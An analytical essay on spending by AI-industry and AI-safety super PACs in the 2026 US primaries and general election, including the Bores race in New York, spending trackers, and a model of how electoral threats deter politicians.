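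Data centers were the exception. MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reports that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements that mentioned them. That is about 2% of the more than $2.2 billion that Wesleyan Media Project counted by June, and the share is probably lower because total spending kept growing over the summer. The industry also responded with its own advertising on the issue. In August, Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit, announced a campaign starting in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group had about $50 million in cash and planned to argue that the country can build the infrastructure while protecting communities.

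Public First's network has sometimes advertised on the more popular parts of AI policy. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) describes a Tennessee advertisement supporting Senator Marsha Blackburn's bills on children's online safety and a national AI framework. In Nebraska, the network backed Senator Pete Ricketts, who wants to keep AI chips from foreign adversaries. Voters can support these policies without worrying about catastrophic risk.

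None of the experiments above tested a message about catastrophic risk, and Swayable's archive ends in 2020, before AI was an election issue. The nearest evidence is Politico's poll of hypothetical candidates and reports from canvassers. A friend of Smith's who also canvassed for Bores found that the quickest way to win over a New York voter was to mention that one of Trump's biggest donors was funding the attacks on Bores. This happened perhaps half a dozen times, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the poll, which suggests that voters react more to who is paying than to AI policy.

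Advertising on other subjects has a disadvantage for safety advocates that it doesn't have for the industry. A candidate who wins with advertisements about immigration has no reason to think that voters care about AI, so the group that paid for them has only its money to influence the candidate with. An advertisement about AI might raise the salience of the issue but gain fewer votes, and how many fewer is uncertain. Swayable's *Six insights for building winning campaigns in 2026* says that the best tenth of the advertisements it tested in 2025 could persuade voters whatever the subject. Swayable sells these tests, and some of the top tenth probably scored well by chance, but the claim is cheap to check. Hewitt and colleagues put the cost of testing at about $15,000 to produce an advertisement and $2.50 for each person who watches it, so a safety group could estimate how many votes it would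 lose by advertising about AI before spending millions on television.

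## Two primaries that tested AI safety money

A small group's best chance of changing who sits in Congress is in a primary. In June 2026, Darializa Avila Chevalier, a graduate student and community organizer, beat Representative Adriano Espaillat in the Democratic primary for New York's 13th District by 2,737 votes. Espaillat had won the 2024 general election with 83.5% of the vote, so about 73,000 primary voters in effect chose the representative of more than 750,000 people. In the neighboring 14th District, fewer than 36,000 people voted in Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's primary. Party labels didn't help voters choose in either contest because all the candidates were Democrats.

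A crowded field further reduces the number of votes needed to win. Most states nominate whoever gets the most votes, even if that is well short of half. Texas and a few other states require a majority, and the run-off gives the leader's opponents a second chance to unite.

Donors worried about catastrophic risk have twice spent more than $10 million supporting a Democrat running for an open House seat, and both candidates came second in their primaries.

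### Carrick Flynn in Oregon, 2022

Oregon gained a sixth House seat after the 2020 census, so the seat's first Democratic primary, in May 2022, had no incumbent. One candidate, Carrick Flynn, had worked on pandemic preparedness and AI policy and had never run for office. He grew up in rural Oregon but had spent much of his career elsewhere. He was part of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Many AI safety donors come from that movement.

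The movement's best-known donor was then Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He funded Protect Our Future, a super PAC whose main stated aim was to elect candidates who would champion pandemic prevention. Most voters liked that cause but few ranked it first, which was also true of preventing an AI catastrophe. The PAC spent more than $10 million supporting Flynn. House Majority PAC, which is close to the Democratic leadership in the House, added about $1 million, and Flynn's rivals jointly protested against the party taking sides.

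Andrea Salinas, a state legislator with union support, won with about 37% of the vote. Flynn got about 18%, or 13,000 votes. Protect Our Future spent more than $750 for each of those votes, including the ones he would have won anyway. At the earlier estimate of $250 per net vote, $10 million would have gained Flynn 40,000 net votes, more than half of all votes cast. Flynn's actual result is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply once everyone in a district has seen the advertisements.

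The money probably also did some harm, because reporters and rivals could ask why a billionaire in the Bahamas cared so much about a seat in the Willamette Valley. The connection, already awkward during the campaign, became a serious embarrassment after FTX collapsed that November and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

Flynn's supporters disagreed about which mistake mattered most, but hardly anyone blamed a lack of funds. One donor concluded that backers should find out early whether voters like a candidate, and that winning a local election is good evidence that voters do. The same donor gave to Alex Bores in the 2026 cycle, partly because New Yorkers had already elected Bores to the state legislature.

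### Alex Bores in New York, 2026

New York's 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan. Jerry Nadler, who had served in the House since 1992, announced his retirement in September 2025, and many candidates ran to succeed him. Bores represented part of the Upper East Side in the State Assembly. Micah Lasher, an Assembly member from the Upper West Side, had endorsements from Nadler, Governor Kathy Hochul and former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, and George Conway, a former Republican who promised to impeach Donald Trump.

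Leading the Future announced in November 2025 that it would try to defeat Bores because of his work on the RAISE Act, partly as a warning to other legislators. It ran its first advertisements, about his time at Palantir, before the end of the year. In January, City & State (2026) reported that Bores had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter alleging that an advertisement made false statements, and that the group was not backing down.

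Bores's campaign had not planned to make AI safety its central theme, according to *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (Nguyen, 2026). It did so after the attacks, and Bores told voters that supporting his rivals meant supporting unregulated AI.

Money on Bores's side arrived late. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* gives the totals for early March, and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* gives a later snapshot.

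| Date | Spent against Bores | Spent for Bores | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March 2026 | $1.95 million | $0.60 million | Transformer |
| Later in the campaign | $4.17 million | $5.50 million | Transformer's tracker |
| Primary day, June 23 | $8.15 million | $19.4 million | Nguyen |

About 97% of the money for Bores came after early March, when returns had probably begun to diminish.

Reported totals for Bores's side differ because some count only Public First and others count every super PAC that helped him. Stan puts Public First's spending at about $15 million. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* puts it at roughly $12 million, out of more than $18 million from all groups backing him. Sledge found that the two big networks together spent $21.3 million on the race. Subtracting the spending against Bores leaves about $13 million for Public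 First.

The rest came from three other groups. Dream NYC began with a very large donation from one Anthropic employee. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire and co-founder of the payments company Ripple, created You Can Push Back to counter OpenAI's influence. Guardrails Alliance promised $250,000 in the last week or so.

This support also caused problems. Nguyen describes how Politico's New York staff investigated at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted in favor of Bores. The evidence suggested that Larsen's group was behind them, and the group declined to comment. Lasher and Schlossberg both told voters that Bores would serve the cryptocurrency industry, similar to what Flynn's rivals had said four years earlier.

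The race also drew non-AI outside money. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that Bloomberg put in $10 million to support Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8.15 million, that made $18.15 million spent against Bores, compared with $19.4 million for him. Journalists mostly described Bores's side as outspending the industry by more than two to one, but total spending for and against him was nearly equal.

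### The polls and the vote

Few independent pollsters surveyed the district, and several of the polls came from groups with a stake in the result. In one week at the end of February, Leading the Future's poll and one for Conway's campaign both had Bores at 11%, while Public First's had him at 20%.

| Dates in 2026 | Pollster | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–9 | Schoen Cooperman | 9% | 8% | 23% | 33% |
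| February 22–25 | Schoen Cooperman, for Leading the Future | 11% | 6% | 23% | 36% |
| February 26–27 | Public Policy Polling, for Public First | 20% | 19% | 18% | 30% |
| February 25–March 2 | GQR, for Conway | 11% | 11% | 25% | 33% |
| March 9–13 | Hart Research | 19% | 14% | 22% | 31% |
| April 16–22 | Honan Strategy Group | 19% | 28% | 20% | 23% |
| May 6–9 | Hart Research | 21% | 20% | 17% | 28% |
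| May 16–17 | Emerson College | 20% | 22% | 11% | 32% |
| June 23 | Result | 34.9% | 38.9% | 10.9% | |

Bores probably gained support in late winter and then stayed at around 20% through the spring. The two Hart polls, which are the easiest to compare because the same firm took both, show him moving from 19% to 21% in two months. Another May poll had him at 26%, but it did not report undecided voters separately.

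Lasher beat Bores by 41,940 votes to 37,637, a margin of 4.0 percentage points. In Emerson's poll five weeks earlier, a third of voters were undecided. Between that poll and the vote, Bores gained about 15 points and Lasher about 17, so the late advertising did not give Bores an advantage among voters who decided late.

The map shows that the vote split partly by neighborhood. Lasher, Nadler's chosen successor, won the Upper West Side comfortably, as might be expected, and also carried many precincts on the Upper East Side, where Bores should have been strongest. Bores did best in younger areas such as Kips Bay and Hudson Yards.

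### Three explanations of the result

Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thought the outcome was simply a defeat for the safety side. Public First had wanted to claim it elected a champion of AI regulation, but it couldn't. When Public First's Brad Carson called the loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", Kovacevich told Politico that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

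The industry's attacks may have beaten Bores. He lost by 4,303 votes, so the $8.15 million of attack advertising decided the race if it lost him at least one net vote for every $1,900 spent. The earlier estimate for House primaries was about $250 per net vote, so the attacks could have been much less effective than that and still decided the race. But if the advertisements for Bores worked equally well, they gained him more votes than the attacks lost him, and most of the money for them would have gone elsewhere if Leading the Future had left him alone. The attacks may well have lost him votes and still helped him overall by drawing in that money.

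Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the pro-regulation advocacy group Encode AI, argues in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that the attacks did more than bring in money. He says Bores was polling in the single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash took him "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Liz Smith, a Democratic strategist in New York, told Nguyen that Bores was not well known before AI companies targeted him.

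In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, published the day before the vote, Piper (2026) suggests why this could happen with AI when it had not with cryptocurrency. Fairshake's attacks worked in 2024 because most voters were not paying attention to crypto. Piper argues that Americans were starting to care about AI, so they learned something they wanted to know about a candidate from seeing AI investors attack that candidate. The polls of AI backers and the canvassers' reports in the previous section are consistent with this argument.

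Bores's rise is weak evidence of a backlash against the attacks. Every poll in the table was taken after the attacks began, and Bores was still at 9% in the earliest. Lasher, whom no AI group attacked, rose further, from 6–8% in the Schoen Cooperman polls to 39% on primary day. Serious candidates tend to gain support as undecided voters choose, and Schlossberg and Conway were losing support at the same time. But the attacks clearly brought Bores national news coverage that few House candidates get.

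Leading the Future's own conduct is slightly better evidence of whether its advertisements won the race. Its election-night statement did not mention Bores, though a group that believed its advertisements had won would have had good reason to say so. A person familiar with its strategy also told Politico that it was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale.

The last explanation is that voters would have elected a supporter of AI regulation either way. Lasher co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on data centers. When a reporter asked, Bores could not name a policy disagreement between them. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it would not be crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores, since Lasher might be worse for the industry. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two big AI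 companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

This account is right about policy, but it explains little about voters or the effect of money. Lasher supported the RAISE Act before any super PAC entered the race. Rogelberg cites research by David Shor's firm, Blue Rose Research, in which AI had gained more importance than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. People in the district who talked informally to The New Yorker were just as concerned about affordability, Israel, Trump and the direction of the Democratic Party. The result shows at most that two candidates who wanted to regulate AI could win almost three-quarters of the vote in a very Democratic district.

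A Republican primary on the same day took place in much less friendly territory. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, had introduced an AI transparency bill and refused to drop it when the White House pressed him to. He made an issue of AI super PACs and their wealthy donors, and won the primary for a state Senate seat. Axios concluded that challenging the industry was not proving politically toxic. The result is encouraging for advocates but far from a full test, because state Senate primaries are small and Fiefia faced nothing close to $8 million in attacks.

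The New York race also used money that safety donors could have spent elsewhere. According to the Transformer tally that Rogelberg uses, pro-safety super PACs had spent nearly $28 million on the whole 2026 cycle by late June. About 70% of that, $19.4 million, went to Bores's race. The industry side spent a little over a third of its $22 million attacking him. Safety donors therefore put most of their early money into a contest between two supporters of the same AI law, so what they gained depends mainly on how other politicians reacted.

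### The other 2026 primaries

Outside New York, the two networks rarely opposed each other. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports that all three Republicans backed by Leading the Future, the industry's network, won on March 3: Gober and Steinmann in Texas, and Laurie Buckhout in a North Carolina district that mapmakers had just made more Republican. The Texas Tribune found that the network paid for nearly half of all advertising for Gober, which may have helped him avoid a run-off.

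Public First's results looked worse that night. Allred, Mealer and a third Texan, Carlos De La Cruz, still faced run-offs in late May, and Foushee led in North Carolina by only just over 1,000 votes. But CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that by early July every candidate the network had supported, except Bores, had won.

Industry-funded groups had a harder time in the Illinois primaries later in March. An unusual number of open seats had produced competitive races, as Fortune (2026) describes, and the spending by AI and crypto groups itself became controversial. Leading the Future backed two former members of Congress trying to return, and Axios reports that Melissa Bean won and Jesse Jackson Jr. lost. Fairshake did worse in the Senate primary, which Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton won even though the group spent more than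 $10 million against her and millions more on her rivals. Such an expensive loss showed that Fairshake's method, which Leading the Future had copied, was unreliable in a Democratic primary, even on an issue that few voters cared about.

Leading the Future did better in Republican primaries, partly because it often chose candidates who were already strong. It promised to help three candidates in safe Republican seats in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, two of whom Trump had already endorsed, according to Fox News. Trump had not yet endorsed anyone in the Georgia race, which Leading the Future's candidate, Jim Kingston, won.

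State Senator Scott Wiener ran in California's 11th District, in San Francisco, for the seat Nancy Pelosi is giving up. He had a much longer record on AI safety than Allred or Mealer. He wrote SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have set safety rules for the developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Some AI safety donors recommended giving Wiener's campaign the legal maximum, $7,000 across the primary and general elections.

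California's rules make it hard to call that race a win or a loss after the primary. All candidates appear on one ballot, and the top two go on to November whatever their party. In a city as Democratic as San Francisco, both can be Democrats, so party labels may not help voters choose in the general election either. A group with a strong candidate and limited money may therefore have to pay for two campaigns, the second with a much larger electorate.

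CNBC reported that 25 of the 26 candidates backed by Leading the Future whose primaries were held by the end of June had won. Shaw (2026) found a similar pattern in April in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly back incumbents. A more useful count therefore includes only races that went to a run-off, ended within five points, or were for an open seat with no obvious favorite. At least eight of the 2026 primaries with AI money meet these criteria.

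| Primary | AI network's position | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina 4th, Democratic | Public First for Foushee | Won by about 1,000 votes |
| Texas, one Democratic and two Republican run-offs | Public First for Allred, Mealer and De La Cruz | Won all three |
| Illinois, Democratic | Leading the Future for Bean | Won |
| Illinois, Democratic | Leading the Future for Jackson | Lost |
| Georgia 1st, Republican | Leading the Future for Kingston | Won |
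| New York 12th, Democratic | Public First for Bores, Leading the Future against | Bores lost by 4.0 points |

Public First got the result it wanted in four of its five contested races, and Leading the Future did in three of its four, if Bores's defeat counts as a success. These are too few races to show that one side spent more effectively, and adding or dropping one would change either rate a great deal.

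Foushee's race is the clearest case in which safety money may have changed who won. Her lead was about 1,000 votes, so Public First's $1.62 million decided the outcome if it gained her at least one net vote for every $1,500 or so. That is six times the earlier estimate of what a net vote costs, so the advertising could have been much less effective than average and still have decided the race. Public First spent about a tenth as much on her as on Bores, and her race attracted a small fraction of the attention his did.

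## What happened in the November 2026 general election

Republicans lost heavily on November 3, 2026. The next morning, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats could hold as many as 261 House seats and 56 Senate seats, by some measures their best result since Watergate. They won Senate races in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, which Donald Trump had carried by 14 to 18 points in 2024. The swing explains most of the AI groups' results. Groups that attacked Republicans did very well, while groups that backed Republicans in competitive races lost nearly all of them.

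### The record of each group

Public First, the main network on the safety side, reportedly backed 17 candidates for Congress, of whom 10 won. Gage reports that the Democrats it backed won and the Republicans mostly lost, so the seven losers were presumably all Republicans, unless the count includes Alex Bores. In July, Public First co-founder Brad Carson had told CNBC that the network would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, though he may have been including state contests.

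The table lists the races that Gage names, and adds Roger Marshall of Kansas as an Alliance for a Better Future candidate.

| Group and what it did | Candidates who won | Candidates who lost |
|---|---|---|
| Public First, backed Democrats | Manny Rutinel (Colorado 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania 7th), Scott Wiener (California 11th) | |
| Public First, backed Republicans | Pete Ricketts (Nebraska Senate) | Carlos De La Cruz (Texas 35th), Alexandra Mealer (Texas 9th), Rhett Marques (Alabama 2nd), Scott Singer (Florida 25th) |
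| Leading the Future, backed candidates outside safe seats | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat (Florida 25th) | Republicans Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana 1st), Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina 1st) |
| Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans | | Susan Collins (Maine Senate), Mike Rogers (Michigan Senate), Ashley Hinson (Iowa Senate), Roger Marshall (Kansas Senate) |
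| Guardrails Alliance, opposed candidates | | Republicans Jon Husted (Ohio Senate), Flint, Buckhout, Jay Feely (Arizona 1st); Democrat Jimmy Gomez (California 34th) |
| Tomorrow Together, opposed Republicans | | Husted, Marshall, Juan Ciscomani (Arizona 6th), Tom Barrett (Michigan 7th), Derrick Van Orden (Wisconsin 3rd), Rob Bresnahan (Pennsylvania 8th) |

Leading the Future, the industry's main network, spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million supporting Graham, according to Stan. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

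Hashim counts only one competitive race that the network entered, South Carolina, while Gage counts three, perhaps because they treat primary spending differently. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) records $509,000 for Buckhout, all of it in the primary. A network that helps choose a nominee in a competitive district also takes a risk on the general election, so Gage's count is fairer.

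Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group that favors AI development, spent about $2.1 million on its four Senate candidates. Its Kansas advertisement promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would regulate it for their own benefit.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together targeted ten candidates, nine of them Republicans, and all ten lost. Husted was the only candidate both groups targeted.

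### What the spending totals count

Three totals for AI spending in the 2026 elections were in circulation by November, and they measure different things.

| Total | Whose spending | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $63 million | Public First alone | The network's own claim |
| $72.3 million | AI super PACs on both sides | Transformer's tracker, to November 6 |
| $79 million | AI super PACs on both sides | White's tracker, 68 House and Senate seats |

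The $72.3 million is independent expenditures, which committees report to the Federal Election Commission as spending for or against a named candidate. Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker follows a selected list of committees with known ties to the AI industry and sorts them into two sides. The $44.4 million on the "pro-safety" side includes spending by Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together.

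White's tracker uses its own list of committees and totals $79 million. The two trackers also differ on individual races. For Graham, Transformer records $3.2 million of AI money and White nearly $4.1 million, while press reports put it at $4.8 million. A few differences of that size would account for the $6.7 million gap. White's $250 million figure, which many headlines used, also includes about $170 million from cryptocurrency groups.

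Public First's claimed $63 million cannot all be independent expenditures, because Transformer records only $44.4 million for all safety and populist groups combined. Other groups spent at least $4.4 million of that supporting Bores, so Public First's share is at most $40 million. At least $23 million of its claimed spending must therefore have gone to something else, probably issue advertising and other work by its nonprofit, which is the only work Anthropic's gifts are allowed to fund.

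Totals of money raised are less reliable, partly because adding up the receipts of related committees can count the same dollar twice. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Leading the Future's main committee sent its Democratic and Republican arms $10 million each in the spring. That $20 million appears as income for both the main committee and the arms.

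Post-election reports, due at the Federal Election Commission on December 3, may change both trackers' figures, but only slightly. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) counts $3.69 billion of outside spending across the 474 House and Senate races, so the AI groups' share was about 2%. Outside groups as a whole spent 68% of their money attacking candidates. Public First's super PACs had spent less than 4% of theirs that way by late October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

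### Did AI money change who won?

A Republican ran against a Democrat in twenty of the races in the first table, and the Republican lost all twenty. The candidates' parties alone would have been enough to predict every result, so knowing which AI groups had spent money would not have improved the predictions.

Nobody appears to have published a full comparison between the candidates AI groups targeted and similar candidates they did not target. A rough comparison is possible using House Republicans who lost their seats in 2026. The table orders nine of them by their 2024 margin of victory.

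| Republican who lost in 2026 | Winning margin in 2024 | AI group that opposed them |
|---|---|---|
| Gabe Evans (Colorado 8th) | 1 point | Public First |
| Rob Bresnahan (Pennsylvania 8th) | 2 points | Tomorrow Together |
| Juan Ciscomani (Arizona 6th) | 2 points | Tomorrow Together |
| Derrick Van Orden (Wisconsin 3rd) | 3 points | Tomorrow Together |
| Tom Barrett (Michigan 7th) | 4 points | Tomorrow Together |
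| Zach Nunn (Iowa 3rd) | 4 points | None recorded |
| Mike Lawler (New York 17th) | 6 points | None recorded |
| Bryan Steil (Wisconsin 1st) | 10 points | None recorded |
| Bill Huizenga (Michigan 4th) | 12 points | None recorded |

All five targets had won narrowly in 2024. The other four had won by at least as much and still lost, with no AI group on record as opposing them. Steil and Huizenga even had support from cryptocurrency money. In late October, the Cook Political Report, an independent forecaster, rated Lawler's seat a toss-up and Nunn's as leaning Democratic, according to Citation Needed's *Elections*. A swing large enough to defeat Huizenga would almost certainly have defeated Barrett and Bresnahan without any help from Tomorrow Together.

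North Carolina's 1st and Alabama's 2nd make a closer comparison, because in both a Democratic incumbent ran in a district just redrawn to favor Republicans. Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, the Republican in North Carolina. In Alabama, the AI money had instead supported the Republican. Public First had spent $960,000 to help Marques win the primary, and crypto groups spent more than $200,000 supporting Marques or opposing the Democrat, Shomari Figures. Both Democrats won. Guardrails Alliance may have increased the Democrat's margin in North Carolina, but the Alabama result makes it hard to argue that its money was necessary to win.

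Even South Carolina's result is limited evidence that AI money had become a liability. A Democrat who campaigned against data centers won there, in a very Republican state, but Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas, where White records only cryptocurrency spending, and in Kansas, where the industry side spent just $81,000. Leading the Future's loss also does not show that its advertisements failed to win votes, because they may have narrowed a defeat that would have happened anyway.

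Vote margins would give a better test than wins and losses. The standard method is to compare how far two sets of races moved between elections:

**effect = average swing in targeted races − average swing in similar races the group left alone**

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the districts Tomorrow Together targeted moved 11 points toward the Democrats and similar districts moved 10. The estimated effect would be one point. But swings often vary by several points between similar districts because of their candidates and local issues. If the typical difference is four points, an average over six races is uncertain by about 1.6 points either way (four divided by the square root of six), so the one-point effect could easily be chance.

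The effects of smaller campaigns are much harder to detect. By the earlier estimate, $400,000 of television changes the margin in a House general election by about half a point. Detecting that effect reliably would take roughly 250 targeted races, far more than the number of competitive seats. Even perfect data from 2026 could not show whether campaigns of this size worked, so the field experiments on advertising remain a better guide.

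Money could still have decided a very close race. Public First spent $600,000 against Evans in Colorado, which at $267 per net vote would have shifted the margin by about 2,250 votes. Evans had won by 2,449 votes in 2024, so in a year with no national swing that spending alone might have come close to changing the result. In 2026, it decided the race only if Rutinel's margin was below about 2,250 votes. Public First also seems to have spent most of the money late, because Citation Needed's October figures leave less than $100,000 for attacks on Evans.

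Guardrails Alliance's races are the most plausible cases of money deciding the outcome. Three of its targets, Flint, Feely and Gomez, were in contests that White listed as too close to call the day after the election. Gomez's defeat is the most interesting of the three because the swing to the Democrats cannot explain it. Gomez was a Democratic incumbent in a safely Democratic part of Los Angeles. Voters may have been tired of established Democrats, as in Adriano Espaillat's New York district in June, or industry money may have been a liability, and one race can't show which.

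AI could also have affected votes without any group's help, through candidates' own messages and news about data centers. Hashim judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. In the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026, *AISN #85*) call the effect on Congress unclear. They note that more voters in the exit poll cited corruption and the cost of living than AI and data centers.

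### The bipartisan strategy

Public First's reason for supporting candidates of both parties still holds after the election. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need four Republican votes to reach 60, and Trump would have to sign any bill. A group that helps only Democrats also gives Republican officeholders no reason to cooperate with it.

By late October, the network's super PACs had spent $15.6 million supporting Democrats, including $13.2 million on Bores. They spent less supporting other Democrats (about $2.4 million) than supporting Republicans ($6.5 million).

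Much of the money that Public First's super PACs spent on Republican races went to candidates who won their primaries and then lost in November. The super PACs spent $1.5 million supporting De La Cruz, $960,000 on Marques and $857,000 on Singer, plus $740,000 opposing Daniel Franzese, a Republican rival of Singer's. The total, about $4.1 million, is more than half of what the network's super PACs had spent for or against Republicans.

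A primary win has policy value only if the nominee goes on to win the general election. The gain from backing a candidate in a primary is therefore:

**gain = Δp × q × V**

V is defined as before, Δp now applies to the nomination, and q is the nominee's chance of winning in November. If a group expects q to be 0.8 and it turns out to be 0.2, three-quarters of the expected gain disappears. The risk was foreseeable in 2026, since the president's party nearly always loses House seats in a midterm. But few forecasters expected a swing this large, and the network may reasonably have thought that redrawn districts would protect its Republicans.

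These defeats set back AI safety policy less than the money lost on them suggests. Most of the Democrats who won will probably also vote for AI safeguards, and with about 260 seats, Democrats can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. The exception is Florida's 25th District, the only race in the table where the two networks backed opposing candidates. Public First backed Singer, and the industry's network, Leading the Future, backed the Democrat, Moskowitz, who won because of the swing to the Democrats.

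Public First gained less from its spending in the Senate, where Republican votes are scarce. Ricketts survived a difficult race against an independent, Dan Osborn, but Public First had contributed only $263,000, for the primary. Crypto groups spent $13.5 million against Osborn in the general election, so Ricketts has far more reason to be grateful to them. Public First also spent $808,000 supporting Representative Kevin Hern for an open Senate seat in Oklahoma. Oklahoma is a better place to invest in a Republican, because the party's nominee almost always wins there in November.

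Leading the Future's approach to Republicans has held up better. Most of its Republican candidates ran in safe seats, where its money probably changed few results, but they will be in Congress in 2027. A swing against Republicans unseats those in competitive districts first, so the ones who remain come mostly from districts where the primary is the only real contest. If AI safety advocates want Republican allies who survive a bad year, they will have to compete in those primaries, where the industry has already spent money.

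Public First's record also looks much like that of a Democratic group, though it tried hard not to be one. Republicans in competitive seats lost with and without AI money, but few politicians will adjust the record for the national swing. A Republican officeholder could therefore wrongly conclude that Public First's support is worthless, or decide that AI safety is the other party's cause.

Public First described the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might." The industry's candidates lost badly in competitive races, but Public First has no recorded spending against Graham, Flint or Buckhout. Guardrails Alliance attacked two of them, and the swing was probably enough to defeat all three. Hashim, who is sympathetic to regulation, wrote that safety PACs "won big", which is true only if that category includes the populist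 groups. Gage concludes that the bet on Republicans who share voters' worries about big technology companies "did not pay off this year".

Critics of the industry see its retreat as the more telling result. Sledge found that the two networks cut back sharply after the primaries. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a campaign finance watchdog, told Sledge that AI companies had underestimated how much the public despised data center construction. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future had another reason to cut back, since it wants friends in office and gains little from choosing sides in close races. It says it is committed for several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares".

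The election may still move Republicans toward safety rules, though not through the candidates Public First chose. Two days after the vote, Sean Spicer, Trump's first White House press secretary, urged the party to write into law the voluntary company commitments in Trump's AI accord (*Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, Spicer 2026). He made an electoral case, arguing that Republicans had lost ground on AI safety but could win the issue by 2028. One opinion article is weak evidence of a change in the party, but if Republican senators come to agree with Spicer, safety advocates could get the four votes they need.

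## How fear of defeat changes what politicians do

AI money probably decided very few races in 2026. It could still have changed policy through deterrence, because one politician's defeat can influence hundreds of others who were not on the ballot.

A group can deter politicians when someone it opposed loses an election that others are watching and it claims credit. Officeholders elsewhere conclude that crossing the group is dangerous, and some of them change a vote or drop a bill. This can happen even if the group didn't cause the defeat. Other politicians see the advertisements and the result, but they can't see what would have happened without the group's spending, so their fear can far exceed its real effect on votes.

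An officeholder who disagrees with the group has reason to give in if:

**r × h ≥ C**

Here r is how much a vote against the group raises the chance of an attack, and h is how much the officeholder expects an attack to lower their chance of re-election. C, as before, is the smallest gain in that chance that would make up for voting against their own view. Suppose a group can afford five large attacks per election and has 100 opponents in Congress, so r is 5%. If those opponents believe an attack lowers their chance of re-election by 20 points, the expected loss from voting against the group is one point. If an attack actually lowers it by four points, the expected loss is 0.2 points. A member whose C is half a point would vote with the group under the mistaken belief but not under the accurate one.

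A threat can also be much cheaper than a gift. In an example from *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013), a group gives $2,000 to the favorite in a race and would give $10,000 to the underdog if the favorite refused to cooperate. The favorite cooperates as much as a $12,000 gift would have bought. The underdog cooperates as much as they would for an $8,000 gift, because refusing would raise the favorite's gift from $2,000 to $10,000. In total, the group gets $20,000 worth of cooperation for $2,000.

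A gift to the favorite raises the favorite's cooperation and lowers the underdog's by the same amount, so it is worth making only when the favorite is much more likely to win. This would explain why industry groups give mainly to sure winners, a pattern that Chamon and Kaplan confirmed in House elections from 1984 to 1990. Legal limits on those groups' contributions also limited their threats, but super PACs have no such limit.

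In this model, voters dislike what the group wants, so politicians lose some votes by cooperating with it. AI safety advocates have an easier task because most voters favor safeguards.

### Fairshake in 2024

Fairshake, the crypto super PAC, gets most of its money from Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz and the exchange Coinbase. It passes money to one affiliate that backs conservatives and another that backs progressives, according to Citation Needed's *FairShake*. A person familiar with the group told The New Yorker that it would help pro-crypto politicians, but "if you are anti we will tear you apart", as quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror*.

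Fairshake's first famous target was Representative Katie Porter, who ran in California's Senate primary in March 2024. Porter had criticized crypto mining in Texas and was close to Senator Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of the industry. But she had taken no real position on crypto, according to *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* (Mueller, 2025). The blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024), summarizing The New Yorker's reporting, says Fairshake picked Porter from a list of prominent options. Her primary came early in the year, and her defeat would not affect which party held the seat.

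Fairshake spent about $10 million on attacks on Porter that had nothing to do with crypto, including a claim that she mistreated her staff. She came third. The blog Astral Codex Ten says nobody can prove she would have done better without the attacks, but that the conventional wisdom credited crypto with her defeat.

Fairshake's biggest win was the defeat of Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the Banking Committee. Its conservative affiliate spent $40 million to help his Republican opponent, Bernie Moreno. Fairshake said of Brown that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". Tim Scott, the Republican who now chairs the committee, also credited the crypto industry with Moreno's victory.

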